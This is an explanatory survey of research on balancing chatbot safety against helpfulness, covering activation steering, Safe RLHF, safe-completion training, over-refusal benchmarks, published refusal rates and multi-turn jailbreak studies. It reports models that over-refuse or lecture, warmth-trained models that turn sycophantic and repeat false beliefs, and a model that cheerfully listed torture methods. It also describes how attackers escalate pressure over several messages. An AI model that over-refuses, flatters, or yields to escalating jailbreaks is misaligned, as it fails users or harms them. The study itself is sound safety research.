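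On harmless messages, the examples did no measurable damage. OPT-6.7B's share of safe replies rose from 83.2% to 89.9%, and the F1 score of a larger version, OPT-13B, rose slightly. The safety gains also appeared in LLaMA and Vicuna, two other open models from 2023. All three families are now obsolete, so the experiment is best read as a controlled comparison of methods, not as an estimate of how much any of them would reduce conversational quality today.

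### Did people find the safer replies engaging?

Meade and colleagues also asked people to compare replies that the larger OPT-30B generated with and without ten retrieved examples. They used 150 conversations from DiaSafety and 150 from ProsocialDialog, and three annotators answered each question about each pair of replies. "Prosocial" here roughly means constructive and considerate.

| Messages from | Which reply is more … | Without examples | Tie | With examples |
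|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiaSafety | prosocial | 14.4% | 28.9% | 56.7% |
| DiaSafety | engaging | 26.7% | 19.1% | 54.2% |
| DiaSafety | coherent | 16.7% | 33.1% | 50.2% |
| ProsocialDialog | prosocial | 8.7% | 20.2% | 71.1% |
| ProsocialDialog | engaging | 45.8% | 18.9% | 35.3% |
| ProsocialDialog | coherent | 14.2% | 31.8% | 54.0% |

Reducing toxicity did not make replies less coherent on either dataset, or less engaging on DiaSafety. On ProsocialDialog, however, annotators found the safer model less engaging. The paper's abstract omits this result and claims that neither quality declined.

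The loss is probably real, though modest. The paper describes its percentages as majority votes, but they match only a count of all 450 individual judgements (206 is 45.8% and 159 is 35.3%). Annotators preferred the model without examples in 56% of the 365 judgements that were not ties. The margin of error would be about five points if those judgements were independent, and it is somewhat larger because three annotators judged each pair. Annotators also agreed little about engagingness. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as Krippendorff's alpha does, was 0.16 for engagingness and 0.52 for prosociality.

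On ProsocialDialog, retrieved examples made the replies longer on average (30.6 against 22.2), which should have helped them in a side-by-side comparison, so length can't explain the loss. They probably lost because they became preachy. The examples came from the same dataset as the test messages, so they matched closely and the model could copy their manner of correcting people. One user argued that it was fine to say a racial slur when reading aloud from a school book. Without examples, the smaller OPT-6.7B offered to provide such a book but refused to read it to him. With examples, it warned that people might take offence and think badly of him, which is more responsible but less fun to reply to.

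On DiaSafety, the messages were often plainly hostile, and the base model often answered with hostility or nonsense, so a considerate reply could easily be more engaging. Comparing engagingness only in pairs where both replies were safe could separate the effect of safety from the effect of preaching. If the replies generated with the examples were still less engaging, their preachy tone would be the likely cause, and a developer could look for less preachy examples.

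The model with examples was less engaging than the plain OPT-30B, but more engaging than BlenderBot 3, a later Facebook chatbot of the same size whose training had included SaFeRDialogues. It beat BlenderBot 3 on engagingness by 56.4% to 23.3% on ProsocialDialog and by 54.9% to 21.6% on DiaSafety.

### Changing the model's activations

Each layer of a network turns every word piece in a text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model is running, without changing its trained weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on two much newer open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B.

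To find out what to change, they had each model answer the same messages under two kinds of system prompt, one that told it to be abusive and one that did not. They recorded the average activations at one layer for each reply and trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier supplies a direction v, along which non-toxic replies score higher than toxic ones, and a boundary m between the groups. The score ρ of an activation h is its position along v. The team then compared three ways of raising it:

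- Uniform steering adds the same amount c to every score: h′ = h + c·v.
- Target steering acts only if ρ is below m, and moves the score to a fixed value s in the non-toxic range: h′ = h + (s − ρ)·v.
- Mirror steering also acts only below m, and moves the score across the boundary in proportion to its distance from it: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)·v.

Suppose the boundary is at 0 and a word piece scores −3. Uniform steering with c = 6 and mirror steering with α = 1 both move it to 3. But uniform steering also moves a harmless piece from 4 to 10, which may be far outside the range the model normally uses. The two selective methods leave that piece at 4.

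For the toxicity test, the researchers wrote 42 new messages that invited an aggressive reply. The system prompt instructed the model to answer with contempt, insults and personal attacks, and steering had to counteract those instructions. A language-model judge scored non-toxicity and coherence separately, each from 0 to 100.

| System prompt and steering | Llama: non-toxicity | Llama: coherence | Qwen: non-toxicity | Qwen: coherence |
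|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt, no steering | 89.2 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 94.4 |
| Abusive prompt, no steering | 19.6 | 85.5 | 20.8 | 91.4 |
| Abusive prompt, uniform | 85.0 | 90.5 | 86.0 | 92.1 |
| Abusive prompt, target | 83.1 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 94.3 |
| Abusive prompt, mirror | 79.0 | 91.4 | 93.3 | 94.6 |

All three methods removed most of the abuse and kept coherence within about three points of the normal model's. Uniform steering did much worse than the other two on AlpacaEval, a test of general quality, though only slightly worse in this table. In AlpacaEval, a model judge compares two answers to an ordinary request, with a correction for length. The steered Llama competed against the unsteered one, so 50% would mean no loss of quality. Target steering won 44% to 51% of the time, depending on its strength, and mirror steering won 49% to 53%. Uniform steering won only 6% at the strength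 used in the table.

The toxicity scores come from layer 26 and the AlpacaEval scores from layer 29, so the two results don't describe exactly the same setting, but the gap is still too large to ignore. The coherence judge scored fluency, structure, grammar and relevance, and a reply can score well on all four and still be of little use to the person who asked. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned Vicuna showed a similar gap, scoring higher on engagement but much worse on mathematics. Other evaluations of steering may miss such losses. Herbster and colleagues point out that SteeringSafety, a 2025 benchmark that covers 17 safety datasets, doesn't check whether the steered text is coherent.

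The selective methods can also do harm. When used to steer Llama towards honesty, target steering lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 82.2 to 65.8. Many activations from ordinary questions fell on the wrong side of the boundary, so the method changed them when they needed no correction. Mirror steering lowered the score by only about three points. Neither method lowered Qwen's score much, so a developer would have to check each model separately.

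An abusive system prompt is also an unusual source of toxicity. A company that controls its own prompt can delete the instruction, so steering would be most useful when someone else writes the prompt or a bad instruction slips in unnoticed. Grok's posts of July 2025 are a partial parallel, since xAI traced them to faulty instructions, but those instructions did not ask for abuse. The 42 messages don't show whether steering would stop a normally prompted model from answering a slur with "I agree", because that reply contains no insult and the direction v came from replies full of insults.

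Steering can also have effects that don't show in a single reply. Herbster and colleagues ran ten-turn conversations in which they steered a Llama model that had been prompted to be cold towards compassion. Under uniform steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn. It rose less under target steering and stayed stable under mirror steering. They ran the toxicity test only on single messages.

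## How does the trade-off appear in today's assistants?

Most people who write to ChatGPT or Claude want help with something, and only a small share want help with something harmful, so caution affects them differently from how it affected BlenderBot's users. They may get a refusal, a lecture or half an answer, but seldom a sudden change of subject. Developers balance safety against conversational quality mainly in preference training.

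### How preference training weighs two aims

In preference training, developers use judges' choices between pairs of replies to train a reward model, a network that gives any reply a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a judge prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

A reply that scores two points higher than another should win about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

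A single score for an assistant's replies can hide a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons. Workers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply for one set, then tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful reply for the other, so that training could discourage it. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense because, when a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email, the more helpful reply is usually the more harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets did well on both, and the resulting assistant could help with ordinary tasks and politely refuse harmful ones.

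*Constitutional AI*, published by the same company later that year, reported that its earlier assistant often refused controversial questions, and that one objectionable message could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributed this to the workers' choices, which had rewarded evasive replies to harmful inputs. In the new method, a model criticised and revised its own replies according to written principles, and a model also compared replies for harmlessness. The researchers wanted an assistant that would explain its objections to a request.

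### A price on harm

When both kinds of comparison feed one reward model, the balance depends on how much of each the developers happen to include. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) makes the balance explicit. Judges answer two separate questions, which reply is more helpful and which is more harmful. The answers train a reward model R and a cost model C. Training then looks for the assistant that solves

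maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E is the average over messages and replies, and d is the permitted level of harm. In practice, the training maximises

E[R] − λ × (E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the amount of helpfulness needed to offset one unit of harm. The developer chooses a limit on average harm, and training raises λ while average harm is above that limit and lowers it when average harm is below.

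Suppose someone asks how many sleeping tablets are too many. Most people who ask this are worried about a mistake, but a few may want to hurt themselves. The numbers in the table below are invented, and each is an average over everyone who might send the message. The last three columns give R − λC, leaving out the constant λd because it is the same for every reply.

| Reply | Helpfulness R | Harm C | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 6 |
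|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with exact amounts | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 2 | −10 |
| Careful answer: the maximum on the label, warning signs, whom to call | 6 | 1 | 5.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The careful answer is best when the weight given to safety is between 1 and 5. Above 5, refusal is best, even though the careful answer would have served nearly everyone who asked.

This result assumes that a refusal does no harm, which is false for someone who has already taken the tablets. If the scoring gave the refusal a harm of 0.5, the refusal would score −2 at a harm weight of 6, and the careful answer would again score highest. Much over-refusal may arise because judges, human or otherwise, never see what happens to the person who gets no answer.

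Dai and colleagues put Alpaca, a small open model, through three rounds of this training. The share of harmful replies to their test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%, and judges also found the final model more helpful. Alpaca started with almost no safety training, so it had room to improve on both. The limit applies only to an average, so many very safe replies can offset a few dangerous ones.

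### Refusing a harmless question

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for it with 250 harmless prompts of ten kinds. Some use a violent word in an innocent sense, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process. Another 200 prompts have similar wording but are harmful, so a model can't do well on the benchmark by answering everything. Röttger and colleagues attribute most of the false refusals to lexical overfitting, in which the model reacts to a word like "kill" rather than to the meaning of the sentence.

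Handwritten prompts are clear but few, and developers can train on them once they are public. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore generates prompts automatically. A language model writes harmful requests and rewrites them until they are harmless but still look suspicious, and a panel of other models removes any that remain harmful. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts, including a harder subset of about 1,000, plus 600 harmful prompts as a check.

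Cui and colleagues ranked models by how many harmful prompts they rejected and by how many harmless ones they rejected. The rank correlation was close to 0.9, so safer models in 2024 usually also rejected more harmless prompts. This result covers only the models companies had chosen to build, so it doesn't prove that they couldn't have built better ones. The panel's mistakes also affect the results, because if it passes a harmful prompt as harmless, the benchmark counts a sensible refusal as an error.

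### Judging the reply instead of the request

OpenAI changed its approach to refusals when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains the change. Under the older method, called refusal training, the model decides from the request alone whether to comply in full or refuse. This works badly for dual-use questions, where the same information can serve a good or a bad purpose. For example, a question about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas may come from a careful parent or from someone with a grudge, and the model can't tell which from the wording.

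Safe-completion training judges the reply. The model may answer any request as long as what it writes stays within the safety policy, and its reward is a product:

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. Take the question about cleaning products and some invented scores. A full answer with quantities might get 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. An answer that names the products to keep apart, without a recipe, might get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. A flat refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. However safe it is, a refusal that helps nobody earns next to nothing. If the request is plainly malicious, a full answer has a safety score near 0, and the best the model can do is decline and suggest something legitimate, which also counts as help.

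Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model with refusal training, and found GPT-5 both safer on dual-use questions and more helpful. Because GPT-5 was also a more capable model, this comparison alone is weak evidence about the effect of safety training. They also ran a controlled experiment in which only the safety training differed, and the safe-completion model was again safer and more helpful. When the models made mistakes, those of the safe-completion model were less severe.

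OpenAI tested the method itself, but the reasoning behind it is sound. The method's weak point is that the model now has to separate dangerous details from safe ones, and its mistakes can be harder to notice than those of a model that only answers or refuses.

### What developers report for single messages

The fullest recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. They cover single messages in seven languages and 16 policy areas. The harmless rate is the share of harmful requests where the reply gave no real help. The over-refusal rate is the share of sensitive but legitimate requests that the model declined. Anthropic ran each test on the model without a system prompt and on its consumer site, claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

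| Model | Harmless rate, bare | Over-refusal, bare | Harmless rate, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 98.51% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% | 98.79% | 0.55% |

On claude.ai, the models form the kind of frontier described earlier. Opus 5 and Fable 5 are practically tied, Opus 4.8 is slightly safer and refuses slightly more, and Sonnet 5 is the safest and refuses about three times as often as Opus 5. The bare models fit this pattern less well. Sonnet 5 refused far more harmless requests than Fable 5 but was, if anything, less safe.

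The trade-off shows more clearly in what happens to a single model. Between the bare Opus 5 and the claude.ai version, harmful replies fell by 60%, from 3.66% to 1.46%, while over-refusals rose about fivefold. (The system prompt may not explain all of this, because the claude.ai version always reasons before it answers, and the bare figures include runs without that step.)

Whether this is a good bargain depends on who is asking. Suppose claude.ai receives 100 sensitive but legitimate requests for every harmful one. For 10,000 harmful requests, the stricter version prevents 220 harmful replies. The million legitimate requests that come with them produce 3,800 extra refusals. That is

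3,800 / 220 ≈ 17

needless refusals for each harmful reply prevented. Few people would object to that price if the harmful reply explained how to hurt a child. For a question about recreational drugs, many would.

Opus 5 scored lower on safety without the prompt mainly because it sometimes gave too much practical detail about illegal substances and disordered eating. In conversations about eating disorders, for example, it gave numerical targets tailored to the user. Anthropic also found that failures in several areas clustered in requests presented as fiction or as a mock-up.

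Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released two months later, reports a similar pattern: few over-refusals and a slightly lower harmless rate than Opus 5's, again mostly because of illegal substances. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi noticed that Fable 5.2, a model from November, did somewhat worse on these measures. He was not worried, because most rates were still very high and he suspected that the model was often right and the marking scheme wrong. That is only a suspicion, but it is reasonable, because when rates are this high, even a small share of badly labelled prompts can account for many of the remaining failures.

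Computer security shows a larger trade-off, since attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. When Anthropic tested its models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks as well as answer questions, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security work at the highest rate of the models compared, but it also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. In Anthropic's security tests in Claude Code, its programming tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

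### Why the scores went down

In 2025, Anthropic reported harmless rates of 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 and 98.76% for Opus 4.1. The rate rose to 99.78% for Opus 4.5 that November and was 96.34% for Opus 5 the following July. The models probably did not become that much less safe, because Anthropic keeps revising the test and warns that even the same model's score can differ from one system card to the next. Opus 4.8, which came before Opus 5, scored only 97.46% on the July version of the test.

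With 99.78% of replies harmless, the test had become nearly useless for comparing models. If one model failed on 0.22% of harmful requests and another on 0.11%, it would take about 10,500 prompts per model for the difference to exceed its 95% margin of error. If the prompts were so hard that the same models failed on 20% and 10%, about 100 prompts per model would be enough. The test also can't rank four of the five models in the table on child safety, because all four scored 100% on single harmful requests in that area.

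With Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic added tests that it labelled experimental and higher-difficulty. Harder tests can be fairer to a cautious model. Obviously harmful and obviously innocent prompts are easy to write, but a score on them mostly measures whether the model can tell the two apart. Disagreements about how an assistant should behave are usually about the cases in between.

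These difficulties grow when one compares companies. According to thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI builds its disallowed-content tests around the hardest cases, which is why some categories remain well below 100%. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports safety, the tone of refusals and unjustified refusals together, which is useful, but it gives changes from the previous Gemini rather than absolute rates. A reader therefore can't tell whether Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini refuses more harmless questions. To find out, someone outside the companies would have to send all three the same new prompts and use the same judges. Every figure in this part of the section is also a company's report on its own product.

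### When a filter overrules the model

The system card figures leave out refusals caused by the extra safeguards in the finished service, because Anthropic tested the models without them. For its most capable public models, these safeguards include classifiers that can stop the model from answering.

Claude Fable 5 uses a two-stage system like BlenderBot's, but with a much better substitute. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the reply. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company tuned the classifiers conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, and they sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

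Fable 5 itself refused 0.01% of legitimate requests. That figure isn't directly comparable with the filter's, because it counts test prompts, while the filter's counts sessions and surely includes some justified blocks. But if even one session in a hundred contained a mistaken block, users would have encountered the filter's errors far more often than the model's. The over-refusal rate alone gives a false idea of what it was like to use Fable 5 for biology.

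The company has since loosened the filter. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If these were the only two categories, about three quarters of the earlier blocks were in cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If that is true, the company has improved the trade-off rather than given up safety for fewer blocks.

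Claude Opus 5's filter blocked significantly fewer of the security questions that Anthropic judged purely defensive than Fable 5's did, while catching nearly as many of the harmful ones. Part of such a gain can come from choosing better which requests to block. The filter allows Opus 5 to look for weaknesses in source code, which programmers normally have, but still blocks it from looking for them in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need.

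### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal rate does not distinguish "I can't help with that" from a patient explanation of why a conspiracy theory is false. Both count as harmless replies to a hateful request, though only the explanation is worth reading. Anthropic's policy experts also read the test conversations and found two improvements that the rates don't show. Opus 5 explained its objections more often than Opus 4.8 did, and it more often answered extremist claims with law or research.

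They also found a drawback in Opus 5's longer replies, which sometimes gave away too much. When it declined to help with a network of fake social media accounts, it explained its refusal in such detail that the user could have learned how platforms detect such accounts. An answer can also be too cautious without being a refusal. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 lists improvements but mentions "wet blanket" responses as a caveat.

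Tests of mental health conversations have a similar gap. thezvi complains that OpenAI's measures for self-harm and emotional reliance count only policy violations, when the most important question is whether a reply helped or hurt the user. He is right that a reply can follow the policy and still hurt the user. For example, giving a suicidal person only a telephone number breaks no rule, but it may end the only conversation that person was willing to have.

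Researchers have begun to ask users what they think of different styles of denial. In *"As an AI language model, I cannot"*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared several and found that people considered brief, unexplained denials the most frustrating and least useful. Participants generally liked denials that steered them towards something the model could do. This resembles the older finding that people preferred non sequiturs to canned replies, except that the new subject is now related to the request.

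In the largest of these studies, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people each evaluate eight pairs of a request and a reply, for a total of 3,840. The best-received way to withhold content was partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but omits actionable details. It cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's reason for asking made almost no difference. This helps developers because they can control how a model replies but can only infer a user's motives.

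Zheng and colleagues then looked at nine current models and found that they rarely gave partial answers without being instructed to. Six reward models also undervalued such answers. If reward models like these guide preference training, they will make assistants less likely to give partial answers, the kind of refusal that people mind least. The safe-completion reward should have the opposite effect.

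Partial compliance has its own risk, though. The participants judged how a reply came across, and a pleasant reply can still contain unsafe detail. Opus 5 failed in this way on drugs and eating disorders, where its attempts at harm reduction (advice that makes a risky activity less dangerous) were too specific. A flat refusal is unlikely to include such detail. User studies and safety tests would be more useful if the same replies were scored for both.

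### Does a warmer assistant give in more easily?

Developers train assistants to be warm as well as safe, because people like warmth, but this can make the assistants less likely to contradict a user. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*. They fine-tuned five models on replies rewritten in a warmer tone, with the content unchanged. The warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They repeated conspiracy theories, gave bad medical advice and more often confirmed a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these failures.

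This is another case of the yea-sayer effect. Here it comes from training for a quality that users value, which Sun and colleagues suspected was also the cause in BlenderBot.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, asked whether warmth also makes a model more likely to carry out harmful requests. They suspected that the training examples were responsible. In most friendly conversations, the warm speaker also does what the other person wants, so a model may learn warmth and compliance together. To separate warmth from compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary chatbot conversations so that the user was blunt and sceptical while the assistant stayed warm and calming. Their main test used 300 harmful instructions. The table gives each model's jailbreak rate, which is the percentage of these instructions it did not refuse.

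| Fine-tuning data | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 95.7 | 40.3 | 60.7 |
| Warm replies | 51.7 | 56.3 | 49.0 | 36.0 |
| Blunt users, original replies | 18.0 | 22.3 | 35.7 | 32.3 |
| Blunt users, warm and calming replies | 42.3 | 27.7 | 41.3 | 26.7 |

Ordinary warmth training raised the rate of unsafe replies on SmolLM3 and Qwen and lowered it on Llama and Mistral, so warmth training doesn't always make a model less safe. Llama is a special case because the version tested had so little safety training that almost any further training could have helped.

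The warm and calming replies did better than ordinarily warm ones on all four models, and all four models also became warmer than before training. (The warmth score measures how much more likely GPT-2 finds a reply after words like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said".) This main result of the paper is encouraging because it suggests that some of the conflict between warmth and safety comes from the examples developers happen to use.

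The evidence for the method is weaker than Cheung and Yang suggest. They write that it improved both of their safety measures on all four models. But on one measure, a set of 265 prompts that includes many indirect attacks, Qwen gave more harmful replies after training on their data than after training on ordinary warm replies (37.7% against 32.1%). The method did not consistently improve on the untrained models either, since the jailbreak rates of SmolLM3 and Qwen ended slightly higher than they began. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only three of the eight differences between the method and ordinary warmth training were statistically significant. The results were better in a repetition with mental health conversations, where the new data did better than ordinary warmth training on both measures for every model, and five of the eight differences were significant.

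The table also shows a drawback of the warm replies that the paper plays down. Blunt users with the original replies gave the lowest jailbreak rate on three of the four models. Adding the warm replies raised it again, on SmolLM3 from 18.0% to 42.3%. For Llama and Qwen, this could be seen as a trade-off for warmth, since the version without warm replies was colder. For SmolLM3, the two versions had the same warmth score, so the warm replies seem to have brought no benefit.

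The two sets of data in this comparison could also differ in more than tone. The prompt for calming replies told GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when necessary and not to agree with manipulative framing, while the prompt for ordinary warm replies had no such instructions. Cheung and Yang say that their source conversations contained no harmful prompts, so the extra instructions may have had little effect. Giving both rewriting prompts the same safety instructions would rule out this difference.

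The scoring could also mislead. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained one of about 30 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry". A model that has learned to soothe people may say it is sorry and then answer the question, and its reply would still count as safe.

Cheung and Yang also did not test for over-refusal, so nobody knows how many harmless requests their safer models would turn away. Their examples give some reason for concern. When asked for ways to torture someone, the model with ordinary warmth training provided them in a cheerful reply. The model trained on their data replied with an apology, a claim not to be sure what the user meant by torture, and an offer to help if the user would explain. This second reply is warm and, for the moment, safe, but it makes no sense because the question was clear.

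## What does a single-turn test miss about an adversarial conversation?

In an adversarial conversation, the user deliberately tries to obtain unsafe replies and can use more than one message to do so. A single-turn test would record the reply about torture as safe and go on to the next prompt, but in real use the person can respond. The model offered to help if they explained what they meant, and someone who wants unsafe content can accept the offer, reword the request or try another approach.

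### What later messages add

A refusal may show an attacker which part of the request triggered it, so that the next message can leave that part out. When Xu and colleagues paid workers to provoke chatbots, the workers grew more successful as each chat went on. The odds of an unsafe reply (its probability divided by the probability of a safe one) rose by about 15% with each message from either speaker. This figure comes from a logistic regression (coefficient 0.14, e^0.14 ≈ 1.15) that allowed for differences between chatbots, between sets of instructions and in the workers' experience.

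Xu and colleagues believe the workers were finding the weak points of the particular bot they were talking to. Practice also helped, and each additional chat a worker did raised the odds by about 4%. But the workers' own messages also became more offensive during a chat (the odds rose about 12% per message). Language models tend to match the tone of their input, so the more offensive context may explain some of the increase. Giving half-finished chats to workers who had never talked to that bot would help separate the two effects.

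An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which looks innocent alone. Subtler messages were already better than open hostility at provoking bots in 2020. When Xu and colleagues advised workers to rely less on obvious profanity, the odds that a worker's message was unsafe fell by 30%, but the odds that judges later found the bot's reply unsafe rose by about a fifth.

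Finally, the model's earlier replies become part of its input. If it has already complied with a mild version of a request, the context contains an example of cooperation, and the model may keep complying. The reverse can also happen. Anthropic's early assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message.

Once Xu and colleagues had trained their safety classifier on provoked chats, letting it read the whole conversation raised its F1 only from 78.3 to 80.8. This doesn't show that history has little influence on what a chatbot writes next, because the classifier had an easier job than the chatbot. It only had to recognise an unsafe message that someone had already written, and an insult is usually recognisable whatever led up to it.

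### How small risks add up

Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe, regardless of what came before. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in a 14-reply conversation is then 1 − 0.99^14, or about 13%. A model that looks 99% safe in a single-turn test would give an unsafe reply in about one in eight of these conversations.

The risk may also rise during the conversation. Each chat in the 2020 experiment had 14 messages, seven of them from the bot. The odds grew by a factor of 1.15², or about 1.32, from one bot reply to the next. The table applies that growth to a bot whose first reply has a 1% risk.

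| Bot reply | Risk of this reply, if it rises | At least one failure so far, rising risk | At least one failure so far, constant 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3rd | 1.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 5th | 3.0% | 9.0% | 4.9% |
| 7th | 5.1% | 17.1% | 6.8% |

By the seventh reply, the risk per reply is five times what it was at the start, and the chance of at least one failure is two and a half times what it would be if the risk had not risen. The 1% is only an example. In the actual chats, about a quarter of the bots' replies were offensive.

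These calculations assume that failures are independent, so they can overstate the danger if failures cluster. If 2% of conversations carried a 50% risk on every reply and the others carried none, a single-turn test would still measure an average risk of 1% per reply. But only about 2% of 14-reply conversations would contain an unsafe reply, compared with 13% if failures were independent. The failure rate of conversations therefore can't be calculated from a single-turn score alone, even if the risk never rises during a conversation.

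### A medical test with four messages

Two models with the same single-turn score can behave very differently once the user persists. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) started with 466 medical questions that invite an unsafe answer, such as whether bleach is safe on a wound. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played a user who read each reply and pressed for more in three further messages. It also scored every reply on a five-point scale, where three or more counted as unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe replies at each stage.

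| Model | First reply | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

On the first reply, the difference between how often GPT-4.1-mini and Claude were unsafe was well within chance. By the fourth, GPT-4.1-mini was unsafe 19 times as often as Claude. Sheoran and Hao suggest that GPT-4.1-mini treated the growing context as a sign that the user was legitimate, while Claude treated persistence as suspicious. They can't inspect how either company trained its model, but Claude explicitly pointed out the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth, which supports their explanation of Claude's behavior.

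The experiment also shows that an attacker gains little from rewording messages to fit the model's replies, but much more from choosing which kind of pressure to apply. With follow-up messages written in advance, GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate reached 58.6% by the fourth reply. When the attacker reworded the messages but applied the same kinds of pressure in the same order, the rate was 59.7%. When the attacker could also choose the kind of pressure, the rate was 78.8%.

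Claude's 4.1% is less reassuring than it looks. At least 31.8% of its conversations contained an unsafe reply, because that many began with one. The attacker was also rather weak. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the attacker, Claude's second reply was unsafe 49.4% of the time. It is unclear what would have happened after that, because the attacking Claude increasingly refused to write attacks (54% of the time by the fourth message), and the program passed on its refusals as though the user had written them.

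The judge saw only the latest message and reply, so it could have missed a reply that was unsafe only because of something earlier in the conversation. Neither model had a system prompt, and Sheoran and Hao expect products to be safer than these results suggest.

The test contained no harmless conversations, so it didn't measure how preventing unsafe replies might harm ordinary patients. A frightened person who repeats a question may look much like an attacker, and an assistant that accuses them of manipulation has failed them. Sheoran and Hao tried a defence in which a classifier read each message and, if it detected a harmful category, attached a warning for the model to read before it replied. This cut GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate on the fourth reply from 78.8% to 26.6%. But the same classifier raised false alarms on 45% of 100 harmless questions from XSTest, and one based on Claude did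 so on 16%. Both rates come from single messages, so they don't show how often the classifiers would misjudge a long, worried and honest conversation.

Safety more commonly declines over a conversation, as it did in *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical test in Japanese. The median safety score fell from about 9.5 at the first stage to 6.5 at the second and 5.5 at the third. A median over many models can hide a model that improves, as Claude did in the English test.

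### Fifteen models and two rankings

The largest recent comparison of single prompts and conversations comes from Cisco. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and a total of 6,986 attacks in conversations. The attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial attempts that obtained an unsafe reply, ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations. The table shows seven of the models.

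| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

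Gemini 3 Pro performed better than Nova Lite on single prompts but worse in conversations. Conley and Chang conclude that neither result can stand in for the other and recommend that companies publish both.

The size of each change is harder to interpret because the two tests used different attacks. Nova Lite's rate was 35 points lower in conversations than on single prompts. But an attacker with a whole conversation can always open with the best single message and stop if it works, so conversations should never look safer in a fair test. The single prompts must have been harder for Nova Lite to resist than the attacks in the conversations. The same kind of mismatch could account for part of Gemini's 55-point rise.

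The change in ranking is more convincing, because a general difference in difficulty would not explain why the models moved in opposite directions. But the change may be due more to the kinds of attack than to the number of messages, since two sets of single prompts that use different tricks might also rank the models differently.

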